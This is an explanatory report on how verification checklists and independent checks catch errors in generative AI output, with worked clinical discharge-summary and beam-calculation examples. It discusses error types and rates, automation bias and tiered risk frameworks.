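# Human-in-the-loop checklists for generative AI in healthcare and engineering: what they can and cannot guarantee

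## What verification checklists are and which errors they target

A verification checklist is a fixed list of checks that a user carries out on the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before relying on it. This report covers checklists for generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. A doctor might use one before signing a clinic note that software drafted, and a structural engineer might use one before copying a chatbot's figure into a calculation. The checklist gives structure to human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. How much this oversight improves safety depends a good deal on the kinds of errors in the output, because a check that finds one kind can miss another.

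### How fluent text comes to be wrong

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. In the formal terms of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a model is a probability distribution D over sequences of tokens, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

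$$D(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} D(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

The product has no term for whether the passage is true. "Moderate aortic stenosis" and "severe aortic stenosis" (degrees of narrowing in the valve through which blood leaves the heart) are both ordinary phrases in a cardiac report, and a model that has learned how such reports read can produce either one equally fluently. True statements are often probable, which is why models are right as often as they are, but truth and probability do not always coincide. The same paper derives a lower bound on how often a model that predicts text well will generate falsehoods, such as references to articles that do not exist, and the bound holds even under ideal conditions.

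Later stages of development probably make this worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests reward guessing. As in a school exam without negative marking, a blank scores zero and a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average, so tuning a model for test scores produces a model that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the human raters whose preferences steer later training often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. An answer's polish therefore partly reflects what raters liked and tells a checker very little about its accuracy.

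### Five kinds of error

A fabrication is a statement that neither the input nor any real source supports. Much of the literature calls this hallucination, often with a wider meaning. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists working with an AI system found that it had reported left ventricular hypertrabeculation, an excess of muscular ridges inside the heart's main pumping chamber, when the source imaging reports contained no such finding. Similarly, an engineer who asks a chatbot for the wind-load rule in a building code might get a clause number that isn't in the code. A reviewer who looks for the source will find the error.

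An omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page shows it. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a summary that correctly recorded a patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the nine-day treatment course was already complete and that the oral drug was a precaution for an unrelated condition. One physician thought the omission was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers saw no risk. In engineering, a summary of a ground investigation might give the strength of the soil but leave out the high groundwater level. To find either omission, the checker has to go through the original record and see whether each important item is in the summary, which takes longer than reading the summary.

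Sometimes the output misreports a real source. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis to "severe". Similarly, a chatbot reading a steel datasheet could report the stress at which a bar breaks as its yield strength, which is the lower stress at which it starts to deform permanently. A citation check that only confirms the document exists would miss both errors.

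Correct facts can also combine into a false statement. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists a clinic note that recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The same kind of error can occur in an engineering calculation. A beam of length L resting on a support at each end, with a single load P at the middle, has a maximum bending moment of PL/4. If the same total load were spread evenly along the beam, the maximum would be PL/8. A draft calculation that takes the right load from the drawing but uses the textbook formula for an evenly spread load will therefore halve the moment. A reviewer who checks the load against the drawing and the formula against the textbook will find both correct.

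In the last kind of error, the input is already wrong and the AI reproduces it faithfully. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged consultations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. Two AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, carried 55% and 60% of the mistakes into their notes. When the patient complained of an itching throat and the interpreter said "burning", both scribes wrote "burning". A clinician who speaks no Spanish heard "burning" too, and would find nothing to correct. An engineer who uploads a superseded drawing is in much the same position, since the answer will match the drawing and not the building. Systems that look up documents before answering have a similar problem when, as *Large language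 models in healthcare* points out, the documents are outdated or incomplete.

### How often the errors occur

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of errors in clinical notes. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4 (version GPT-4-32k-0613, from 2023) wrote notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) contained relevant information that the note omitted.

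The team called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected. By that definition, 84 of the hallucinations (44%) and 286 of the omissions (16.7%) were major. Individual hallucinations were therefore more dangerous than individual omissions, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

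The 1.47% also includes errors other than fabrication. Of the 191 sentences, 82 were invented, about 0.6% of all note sentences. Another 56 negated something from the consultation, 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. These other errors are mostly misread sources and wrongly combined facts, and a reviewer who looks only for invented content could miss them.

The two percentages may not apply to other systems. They pool 18 experiments of 25 notes each, and the experiments varied widely. One used notes that clinicians had written themselves, and another asked the model to repair a deliberately bad note. The model stayed the same, but changes to its instructions and to the steps around it had a large effect on the results. With one prompt, 25 notes contained one major hallucination and 10 major omissions. With a workflow that first extracted a list of facts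 from the transcript, there were 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. All the authors were employees of Tortus AI when they wrote the paper, and the experiments started from prompts in the company's own product. The paper discloses the employment but declares no competing interests.

Newer error counts come from tools in use or on sale. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and rated a sample of their own notes for Taylor and colleagues. The Stanford pilot ran from August to October 2025. In Ontario, officials tested scribes before approving them for purchase, and the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that most of the approved products had produced inaccurate notes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) breaks down the results for products available up to summer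 2025.

| Source | What was counted | Fabricated or unsupported content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in 450 notes and their transcripts | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 clinic notes | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
| Stanford University | 100 discharge summaries | 2% of summaries | 25% of summaries |
| C.D. Howe Institute | 20 vendors | 45% of vendors | 30% of vendors |

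Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the units. The notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged about 29 sentences, so a rate of 1.47% per sentence means roughly two hallucinated sentences in every five notes. The Ontario figures count a vendor once, however many errors its product made, and give no rate per note. Definitions also vary. *Beyond human ears* reports that some studies count only factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions. The rates also become outdated quickly. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a newer model did significantly better than an older one on the same prompt, partly because it wrote longer notes, though its longer notes contained more wrong additions than its shorter ones.

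Despite these differences, omissions were the more frequent error wherever people counted sentences, notes or summaries. A checklist that covers only whether each statement on the page is correct cannot catch omissions. Serious errors were a minority, but not a negligible one. Of the 356 Davis notes, 19 (5.3%) contained an error that the physician placed in the top two grades of a six-grade harm scale.

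### Three documents called checklists

Two other kinds of document are also called checklists but serve a different purpose. One is the deployment checklist, which an organisation completes about a system. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) is an example. It turns principles such as safety and fairness into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hospital will compare outcomes across demographic groups. A "Reporter" gathers the evidence and a "Reviewer" judges whether it meets each criterion. They do this at planning, before a pilot, before full deployment, and periodically afterwards.

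The other is MI-CLAIM-GEN, a reporting checklist for researchers. *The Minimum Information about CLinical Artificial Intelligence Checklist for Generative Modeling Research* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a paper on a clinical generative model should disclose, including how the researchers chose their patients, whether test data could have leaked into training, and the exact text of every prompt they tried.

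An AI-generated note may still list the wrong drug even if the hospital has completed the Coalition's checklist in full and the tool's developers have reported everything Miao and colleagues ask for. Only a user's verification checklist addresses errors in an individual note.

Such a list can take one of two forms. In the read-then-do form, the user reads an item, carries it out, and moves to the next. For example, the user might open the guideline the chatbot cited, then find the dose, then compare it with the draft. In the do-then-confirm form, the user works as usual, then stops at a fixed point to confirm that nothing was missed. A physician would edit the draft and, before signing, confirm that she has compared the allergies, doses and follow-up plan with the record. The read-then-do form suits unfamiliar work but is slow. The do-then-confirm form interrupts less but relies on memory,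 so a user in a hurry can tick "compared the doses" with only a vague impression of having done so.

### How the checker can fail

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing other evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* applies the term to doctors who trust a polished AI draft and overlook its mistakes. Both can lead a doctor to make a commission error by acting on wrong automated advice, such as continuing a drug the draft wrongly lists, or an omission error by overlooking something because the output left it out, such as an allergy missing from a summary.

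Papers on AI scribes often use "omission error" and "commission error" for the software's mistakes too. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports 36 commission errors and 10 omission errors among 2,160 data points, all made by the scribe. These differ from a doctor's omission error, which is failing to notice a gap in the draft. The distinction matters because a gap need not harm anyone if the doctor notices it.

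The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a check finds. If a stack of draft notes contains 20 errors and the reviewer finds 15, the rate is 75%. Calculating it requires knowing about the five missed errors, which is why experimenters often plant errors in advance. A clinician in ordinary practice sees only the 15 and cannot tell whether the rate is 75% or 100%. The rate probably also varies by type of error, since a fabricated reference and a mistranslated symptom look very different to a reader.

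A checklist lowers the risk of errors if it leads people to find and properly correct errors that would otherwise have got through. It cannot guarantee that a particular note or calculation is free of the kinds of error on the list when the detection rate is below 100%. The residual error rate (the rate of errors left after the check) depends on both how many errors the draft contained and how many the reviewer caught.

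### Four views of what to do

People who accept all of this still disagree about how far to rely on checklists. Advocates of clinical checklists want stricter checks where an error could do more harm. Others, whose view has roots in engineering, prefer an independent check, which reaches an answer without using the AI's answer or reasoning. Sceptics consider human review a weak safeguard in any format, because people stop paying close attention to a system that is mostly reliable, and they want safety to rest on something else. Still others would match scrutiny to the task and aim for calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system only as far as its accuracy on that task warrants.

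## The case for clinical checklists matched to possible harm

Advocates of clinical checklists start from the observation that busy doctors skip steps they know well and would recommend to anyone else. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) give a hypothetical example involving a discharge summary, the hospital's report to the family doctor on a patient's stay and follow-up plan. A resident (a doctor in specialist training) has the hospital's software draft the summary for a patient with several illnesses whose drugs the team has recently changed. The draft is mostly right, but it lists one drug as continued when the team had stopped it. The resident is in a hurry, skims the draft and signs it. The family doctor keeps prescribing the drug, and the patient has a bad reaction and returns to hospital.

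A resident told to "review the output" can truthfully say she did so after a ten-second skim or after ten minutes with the patient's chart, because the instruction does not specify what to check. The instruction "compare each drug in the draft with the medication record" specifies a task that she has either done or not done. She knows when she has skipped it, a supervisor can ask about it, and the hospital can work out how long it takes and schedule time for it. Surgical teams adopted checklists for much the same reasons.

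Nobody has time to check everything in that much detail, so advocates want stricter checks where errors could do more harm. Moëll and Sand Aronsson ask hospitals to write standard procedures for checking AI text against guidelines, primary literature and patient records, and to specify which safeguards each use needs. They oppose a ban because people would probably keep using AI in secret. The hallucination rates they cite range from 1–2% in tightly constrained note-taking to more than 60% on open-ended clinical cases, so a single rule would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

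Some evidence supports human review. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The gain may be smaller for generative AI, because its fluent inventions usually don't look odd on the page, as misheard words often do. Review also takes time. In simulations that *For the record* describes, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, and Moëll and Sand Aronsson concede that checking may use up part of the time the software saves. They nevertheless claim that keeping a human in the loop "can guarantee safe deployments". The remaining 7.8% shows that it can't, but the case for checklists requires only that specific instructions work better than vague ones.

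### How doctors check now

Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed 15 primary care doctors, eight Dutch and seven American, between February and June 2025. To check a chatbot's answers, the doctors compared them with what they already knew, went by gut feeling, reread the text, asked the chatbot further questions, or looked at its sources. "You have to use your own gut to see that," one Dutch doctor said of telling a suitable answer from a weird one. Another preferred Perplexity, a chatbot that lists its sources, and grew suspicious when he saw it relying on a site he considered unreliable. A third could not identify a very sick patient's illness. A model suggested a rare systemic disease, and he looked it up in his guidebook and found the model was right.

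*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) found similar methods among 17 trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany between March and June 2026. Twelve compared AI answers with guidelines or standard reference works, nine relied on their own expertise, six checked the sources the AI gave, and six questioned the AI about its answer. Many used more than one method. Neither study reports a fixed list among the methods.

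Personal knowledge is a reasonable filter for claims about medicine in general, although doctors often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the answer. One of the trainees said that noticing a mistake takes "a certain amount of knowledge". Personal knowledge is a much poorer filter for claims about a particular patient. Both 2.5 mg and 5 mg are ordinary doses of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, so a doctor can't tell from medical training which one a patient takes and has to look it up.

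Questioning the chatbot again may make its diagnoses less accurate. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of ten language models on written cases. Asking "Are you sure?" without adding clinical information lowered the models' overall diagnostic accuracy, because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that a model's reconsidered answer doesn't count as verification, and that the clinician has to consult outside evidence.

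The German interviews also support the point about pressure. Seven trainees thought that the breadth of general practice and the lack of a colleague to ask made it more tempting to accept an answer uncritically. Three admitted that AI answers had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. The trainees mostly used AI on personal devices and free applications, where a hospital or practice cannot build a check into the software. Doctors could still use a checklist there, either from memory or on a card.

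These are small samples, and people describing their own habits may overstate how careful they are. A third of the doctors in the study by Super and colleagues had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so they may check more carefully than most. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, a survey of medical students and residents, 67% of respondents who used generative AI said they cross-checked its output against validated sources most of the time or always. But "cross-check", like "review", can mean many things, and the figure does not show what respondents compared with what.

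### A framework for intensive care

Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) present the most fully developed version of the harm-matched approach in *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care*. They sort uses of a language model into three tiers according to how much harm a wrong output could do to a patient, whether the team could reverse a decision based on it, and how much independent judgement a clinician needs to interpret it and act on it safely. The tier does not depend on how sophisticated the model is, and the same output can belong in different tiers in different settings. An explanation of a resuscitation procedure is in tier 1 if a trainee is revising for an exam, but in tier 2 if the trainee will use the procedure on the ward, because a wrong step could kill someone.

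| Tier | Examples of tasks | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low risk) | Discharge summaries, handover notes, teaching materials | Review for accuracy and relevance; make sure the final text reflects the clinician's own judgement |
| 2 (moderate risk) | Summaries of complex patients for the ward round, interpreting guidelines, comparing classes of drug | Verify against the clinical record or an authoritative source; get a senior clinician to review anything that informs patient management; ask whether the task has changed; document and report implausible output |
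| 3 (high risk) | Drug dosing, ventilator settings, triage, prognosis, end-of-life decisions | No routine use; only governed research or controlled pilots |

The user chooses a tier by answering three questions in a decision aid. The first two are whether an error could directly harm the patient and whether the decision would be irreversible if wrong. A "yes" to either means tier 2 or 3, and a "no" to both suggests tier 1. The third is whether acting on the output requires autonomous clinical judgement. If it does, the task is in tier 3 and the user stops. If not, the task is in tier 2 or below, and the user moves on to the checks for that tier.

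The answers can point to different tiers. Suppose a ward-round summary gives the wrong dose of a blood-pressure tablet. The error could harm the patient, which means tier 2 or 3, but the team could correct the dose the next morning, which suggests tier 1. The sequence has no explicit rule for such cases, although Devanand and colleagues add that anything that informs a decision about managing a patient is at least tier 2. The question about autonomous judgement is also hard to apply, because almost everything a doctor does for a patient takes clinical judgement, so a literal reader could put most bedside uses in tier 3.

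One tier 2 check addresses what Devanand and colleagues call "tier creep", which a one-off classification would miss. A doctor might ask a chatbot to tidy up a handover note, then ask which of the patient's problems looks most urgent, and then ask what to do about it. She has moved from clerical work to treatment advice in three messages without deciding to. The decision aid therefore has the user ask whether she is still doing the task she started, and reassess the tier if she isn't.

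For the most dangerous tasks, the framework rules out the model entirely rather than requiring a longer checklist. This applies however busy clinicians are and however confident the answer sounds. In effect, Devanand and colleagues accept that, beyond some level of possible harm, it is better to do without the output than to rely on someone catching its errors.

Six authors with expertise in intensive care, digital health and informatics agreed on the tiers by discussion, after a narrative review of literature published up to January 2025. They had no prospective trials of language models in intensive care, and nobody has tested whether clinicians who use the framework make fewer mistakes. They call the framework "hypothesis-generating" and say that it is not a guideline ready for practice. The classifications are therefore informed opinions, and other evidence can count against them.

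### Do discharge summaries belong in the lowest tier?

Devanand and colleagues put discharge summaries in tier 1, where errors are supposed to be easy to notice and reverse. That may be true of many fabrications. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the exception was the least experienced. The doctors could see the fabrication in the draft, but the audit also found six omissions, which left no text for them to question.

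*OmitEHR* (2026) suggests that omissions are common. Two clinicians reviewed 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, along with the ten likeliest omissions a detection tool had found in each. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries, and the average was 2.84 per summary. Including omissions that only one clinician confirmed raises the average to 5.64, so the two often disagreed about what a summary should contain. They also had a list of likely omissions to check, which a busy doctor signing a summary doesn't have.

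Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*. Clinicians compared doctors' summaries with ones by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without knowing which was which. The summaries covered 292 hospital stays from one week in April 2025 at a Dutch academic hospital. Total scores were the same. The AI summaries were about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete, with a median completeness score of 4.5 out of 5 against 5.0. Twenty AI summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less. Of these, ten lacked part of the clinical course (what happened to the patient during the stay), nine lacked part of the management plan, and five lacked medication details.

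The raters did not have the patients' full records. They could notice a gap if the other version filled it or if a summary seemed thin, but they would probably have missed a fact absent from both versions. Their finding of no hallucinations likewise means only that nothing looked wrong to them, and an invented but plausible test result would have looked fine. Mehri and colleagues defend the set-up by pointing out that family doctors also read summaries without the hospital record. That is a good reason to doubt that errors are easy to detect once the summary has left the hospital.

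One argument for the tier 1 placement is that many omissions are trivial. In the emergency department audit, the same six doctors wrote notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. The researchers took this as a sign that the items mattered little. They may be right about those items, but doctors can leave out important things too. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, AI-drafted ward-round records for poisoned patients had more omissions than physicians' records, with an average of 1.45 for GPT-5.1 and 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, against 0.68 for physicians. Fabrication rates did not differ significantly.

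Reversibility is doubtful as well. The hospital can correct a draft in seconds while the patient is on the ward, but after discharge another doctor may act on it for weeks. The tiers also treat drugs oddly. A dose that a model calculates is in tier 3, where the user must stop, but a dose that a model copies into a discharge summary is in tier 1, where a general review is enough. Calculation probably goes wrong more often, but a wrong dose does the patient the same harm if it was copied.

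Most discharge summaries should be in tier 2 under the framework's own minimum, because family doctors use them to make management decisions. This means someone should verify them against the clinical record, which fits the evidence on omissions better than tier 1 does.

### Writing an item that someone can carry out

Moving discharge summaries up a tier improves the instruction, but not enough. The rushed resident could satisfy the tier 1 check, "reviewed for accuracy and relevance", by skimming the draft. The tier 2 check specifies what to compare the draft with, but the doctor must still decide which parts to compare.

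Take "check accuracy" as a starting point. "Check the medications" is narrower, but a doctor could do it by reading the drug names and finding them familiar. "Compare the medications with the record" sends her to a source, except that a hospital record may hold several drug lists: what the patient took at home, what the ward gave, and what the patient should take after leaving. A usable item settles these questions in advance:

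> For each drug on the discharge medication list, find it in the draft and compare the dose, unit and frequency. Correct any difference before signing.

Each detail is included because it can be wrong even when the others are right. The thyroid hormone levothyroxine is dosed in micrograms, so writing "mg" instead multiplies the dose by a thousand. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. In both cases the drug and the number would be right, so a doctor who checked only those would miss the error.

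The errors a doctor finds also depend on which document she starts from. If she looks up each drug in the draft, she will find any that the draft has added or wrongly continued, like the stopped drug in the example by Moëll and Sand Aronsson. To find drugs the draft has left out, she has to start from the record. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborn babies in intensive care, also counts contradictions, where the summary and the chart conflict. A comparison in either direction will find those.

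The same precision helps with fabrications. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces instructions for an AI reviewer that list what an invented item can be: a fact, finding, value, name, dose, date, medication or symptom. A person can point to each of these in a draft, which is hard to do with "inaccuracy". The paper's title also suggests that a second AI may not be able to do the whole job. In the *OmitEHR* comparison, a general-purpose checker built on GPT-5-mini found only 0.68 omissions per summary that both clinicians confirmed, against 2.84 for the specialised tool, although the comparison comes from the specialised tool's developers.

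A list of items like these soon gets long, so a hospital could use possible harm to choose which to keep. Taylor and colleagues had doctors grade each error in a note by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, and a hospital could grade each candidate item the same way. Allergies and blood thinners would then belong on almost any list, unlike the spelling of the ward's name.

### A short list applied to one summary

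*One note in three* (2026), a count of mistakes by three AI scribes, includes two errors that make a good example. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and prescribed a drug, but the note omitted the patient's allergy status. In another, the doctor only arranged an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, but the note recorded it as done.

Now imagine a 68-year-old woman admitted with pneumonia. Her record shows that she came out in a rash after her first dose of amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The team recorded a penicillin allergy and switched her to another antibiotic, doxycycline. On the third day she had palpitations and a doctor requested an ECG, but the record contains no result. Her discharge medication list has doxycycline 100 mg once a day for two more days, ramipril 5 mg once a day, and the diabetes drug metformin 500 mg twice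 a day. The follow-up plan is for her family doctor to arrange a chest X-ray in six weeks. The software drafts this:

> Admitted with pneumonia and improved on doxycycline. Palpitations on day 3; ECG showed normal sinus rhythm. Discharged on doxycycline 100 mg once daily for two more days, ramipril 5 mg once daily and metformin 500 mg twice daily. Family doctor to arrange chest X-ray in six weeks.

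It reads well. Doxycycline is a common treatment for pneumonia, the doses are ordinary, and normal sinus rhythm (a regular heartbeat that starts in the usual place) is a common finding. A doctor relying on her knowledge and gut would have little reason to hesitate, but a list of five comparisons gives a different result.

| Item | What the doctor finds | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| For each drug on the discharge medication list, find it in the draft and compare dose, unit and frequency | All three match | Nothing |
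| For each drug in the draft, find it on the discharge medication list | All three are there | Nothing |
| For each test result in the draft, open the result in the record | An ECG request but no result | Deletes the result and finds out whether anyone did the ECG |
| For each entry in the allergy record, find it in the draft | The penicillin allergy is missing | Adds the allergy and the rash |
| For each action in the follow-up plan, find it in the draft with the person responsible and the date | The chest X-ray matches | Nothing |

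The invented ECG result is the fabrication, and the missing allergy is the omission. If the allergy had stayed out of the summary, the family doctor might have prescribed amoxicillin for the woman's next chest infection. If nobody did the ECG, deleting the sentence about it would not make her safer, because she would still go home with palpitations that no one has investigated.

The checklist's usefulness depends on which records it tells the doctor to check. Suppose a nurse had described the rash in a free-text note, but nobody had entered it in the allergy record. A doctor who checked only the allergy record would find no mention of the rash and could tick the allergy item in good conscience. Adding the nursing notes to the item would fix that, but the doctor would have a good deal more to read.

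Some important information is harder to check because it isn't recorded as a list. Drugs, allergies and test results are separate entries in the record, so a doctor can go through them one at a time. The clinical course, the part most often missing from the least complete summaries that Mehri and colleagues found, is spread over days of notes. If the draft had left out the palpitations, none of the five checklist items would have led the doctor to add them. A hospital could add the item "for each day of the stay, find the main event in the draft", but the doctor would have to judge what the main event was, and the two clinicians in *OmitEHR* often disagreed about what belonged in a summary.

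## The case for independent checks in engineering

A doctor checking a discharge summary can compare it with a record that existed before the AI wrote anything. An engineer who asks a chatbot how much bending a new beam must resist has no such record, because nobody has calculated that number before. Many engineers would say she should calculate it again by a separate method and accept the chatbot's figure only if the two agree.

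Engineers were checking computer results by hand before generative AI. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *AI vs Hand Calculations*, computers took over most structural analysis from about 1980, and engineers kept hand calculation mainly for spot checks. In its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), APEGA, which regulates engineers in Alberta, Canada, tells members to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate.

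A chatbot is less consistent than a calculator, which gives the same answer every time. *Can we trust AI with critical engineering calculations*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, explains that a language model rebuilds formulas from patterns in its training and might use a different variant tomorrow. Two engineers writing in STRUCTURE magazine saw this when they gave OpenAI's GPT-5 drawings of five structures, three times each. All five were statically indeterminate, which means that balancing the forces is not enough to solve them. The model read the drawings correctly and wrote its own code to do the calculations, but its answers were often wrong, even on problems it had solved correctly in another attempt. For one structure, it used a different method in each attempt. An engineer who had asked only once could not have told from the answer whether it was right. GPT-5 dates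 from August 2025, and newer models probably do better.

### A beam worked twice

A beam 6 m long rests on a support at each end and carries 10 kN/m, about a tonne per metre, along its whole length. An engineer asks a chatbot for the maximum bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be. The chatbot gives the formula wL²/12, where w is the load per metre and L is the span, and calculates 10 × 6² / 12 = 30 kNm.

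The formula wL²/12 gives the moment at the walls for a beam whose ends are built rigidly into them, but the ends of this beam can turn freely. The arithmetic and units are correct, so an engineer who rereads the answer will find that each line follows from the one before. To catch the error, she would have to remember that the denominator should be 8, and she may have asked the chatbot because she didn't remember.

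She can avoid beam formulas altogether by using statics, the rules for forces in balance. The total load is 10 × 6 = 60 kN, and since it is symmetrical, each support carries 30 kN. Now imagine cutting the beam in the middle and look at the left half. The support pushes up with 30 kN at a distance of 3 m from the cut. The load on that half is 10 × 3 = 30 kN, and its centre is 1.5 m from the cut. The moment at the cut is the difference between the two effects:

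$$M = 30 \times 3 - (10 \times 3) \times 1.5 = 90 - 45 = 45 \text{ kNm}$$

The same steps with letters instead of numbers give the textbook formula for this beam:

$$M = \frac{wL}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{2} - \frac{wL}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{4} = \frac{wL^2}{8}$$

A beam designed for 30 kNm would face a bending moment of 45 kNm, 50% more than it was designed for. An engineer who works out the moment from statics can find this error because that calculation doesn't use the chatbot's formula. Re-entering 10 × 6² / 12 into a calculator would only give 30 again.

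A current model would probably get a beam this simple right, but older ones have made similar mistakes. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B skipped the moment balance for one beam and assumed that the two supports shared the load equally. That shortcut works for the 6 m beam above because the load is symmetrical, but it fails for an off-centre load. An early mistake can also affect later results. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a set of test problems on trusses (frames of straight bars), includes worked solutions with a deliberate sign error near the start. The error makes the support forces and everything calculated from them wrong, although each later step may follow correctly from the one before.

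### The steps of the check

Engineering institutions have recommended most of the steps of an independent check for generative AI, though each usually recommends only a few. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) gives the most detailed advice. IStructE's guide to language models, whose text dates from June 2025, accompanies its *Calculation models* and tells engineers to treat a language model as an inexperienced junior. They should ask it for one formula at a time, with the clause number and a definition of every input and output, and then do the calculation themselves.

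The definitions make the assumptions and units explicit. For the beam, the engineer would write down that the span is 6 m between supports, that the ends can rotate, and that the 10 kN/m includes the beam's own weight. She can then check whether the formula applies to such a beam. Checking units can catch a load in newtons that someone has read as kilonewtons, but it can't distinguish the formula with 8 from the one with 12, because those numbers have no units.

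Next, the engineer opens the governing standard. IStructE tells engineers to keep a copy of the design code at hand and confirm that the model's equations are in it. Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* (July 2025) adds that they should read the wording, context and any cross-references in their own licensed copy, and note which edition they used. This check is more necessary in New Zealand because copyright bars engineers from uploading the country's standards to an AI tool without written permission, so the model may be relying on its training data or someone's summary.

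Invented clauses may be a shrinking part of the problem. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested how accurately models cite Thai law from memory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692, while some weaker models invented thousands. These rates may not hold for building codes, many of which are behind a paywall. A real clause can also be the wrong one to use. IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* warns that a tool built for the first generation of Eurocodes, the European design standards, may need to be retired when the second takes effect. The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Control strategies for structural design* tells engineers to check that the design falls within the code's scope, and cites Ronan Point, the London tower block that partly collapsed in 1968. The engineer with the 6 m beam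 would find wL²/12 in her reference book, but would need to read the heading above it to check that the formula applies to her beam.

The Institution of Engineers in Scotland's *Modelling process* suggests recalculating with a rough hand calculation on a simplified version of the structure, a simpler computer model, or the same model in different software. It also suggests checking whether the values fall in the expected range and whether a symmetrical load gives a symmetrical result.

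Checks of that last kind, including limiting cases, are quick but coarse. The moment should vanish if the span shrinks to nothing and quadruple if the span doubles, and both wL²/12 and wL²/8 behave that way. Putting the whole 60 kN at the middle of the beam gives PL/4 = 90 kNm, which the spread load can't exceed, but 30 and 45 kNm are both below that limit. Checking the moment at the ends is more useful. A support that lets the beam turn freely can't resist bending, so the moment there has to be zero, but an engineer who checks where the chatbot's 30 kNm occurs will find it at the supports.

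Tests check the tool rather than an individual answer. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator adopted in November 2025, suggests running a known calculation, such as a textbook exercise, through the software and recording who ran it and when. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, also suggests varying the inputs and looking for unusual cases where the tool fails. The British Columbia regulator warns that engineers may need to validate a tool's output at every use if its behaviour changes over time.

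*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes thorough testing of a calculation engine on ten standard structures. The results were within 1% of textbook solutions for single-span beams and within 2–3% of models in separate commercial software for the more complicated structures. The developers then rebuilt eight of the cases in a third program to check the reference values. That comparison left out the deflection of two trusses because it depends on exactly how the inner bars are arranged.

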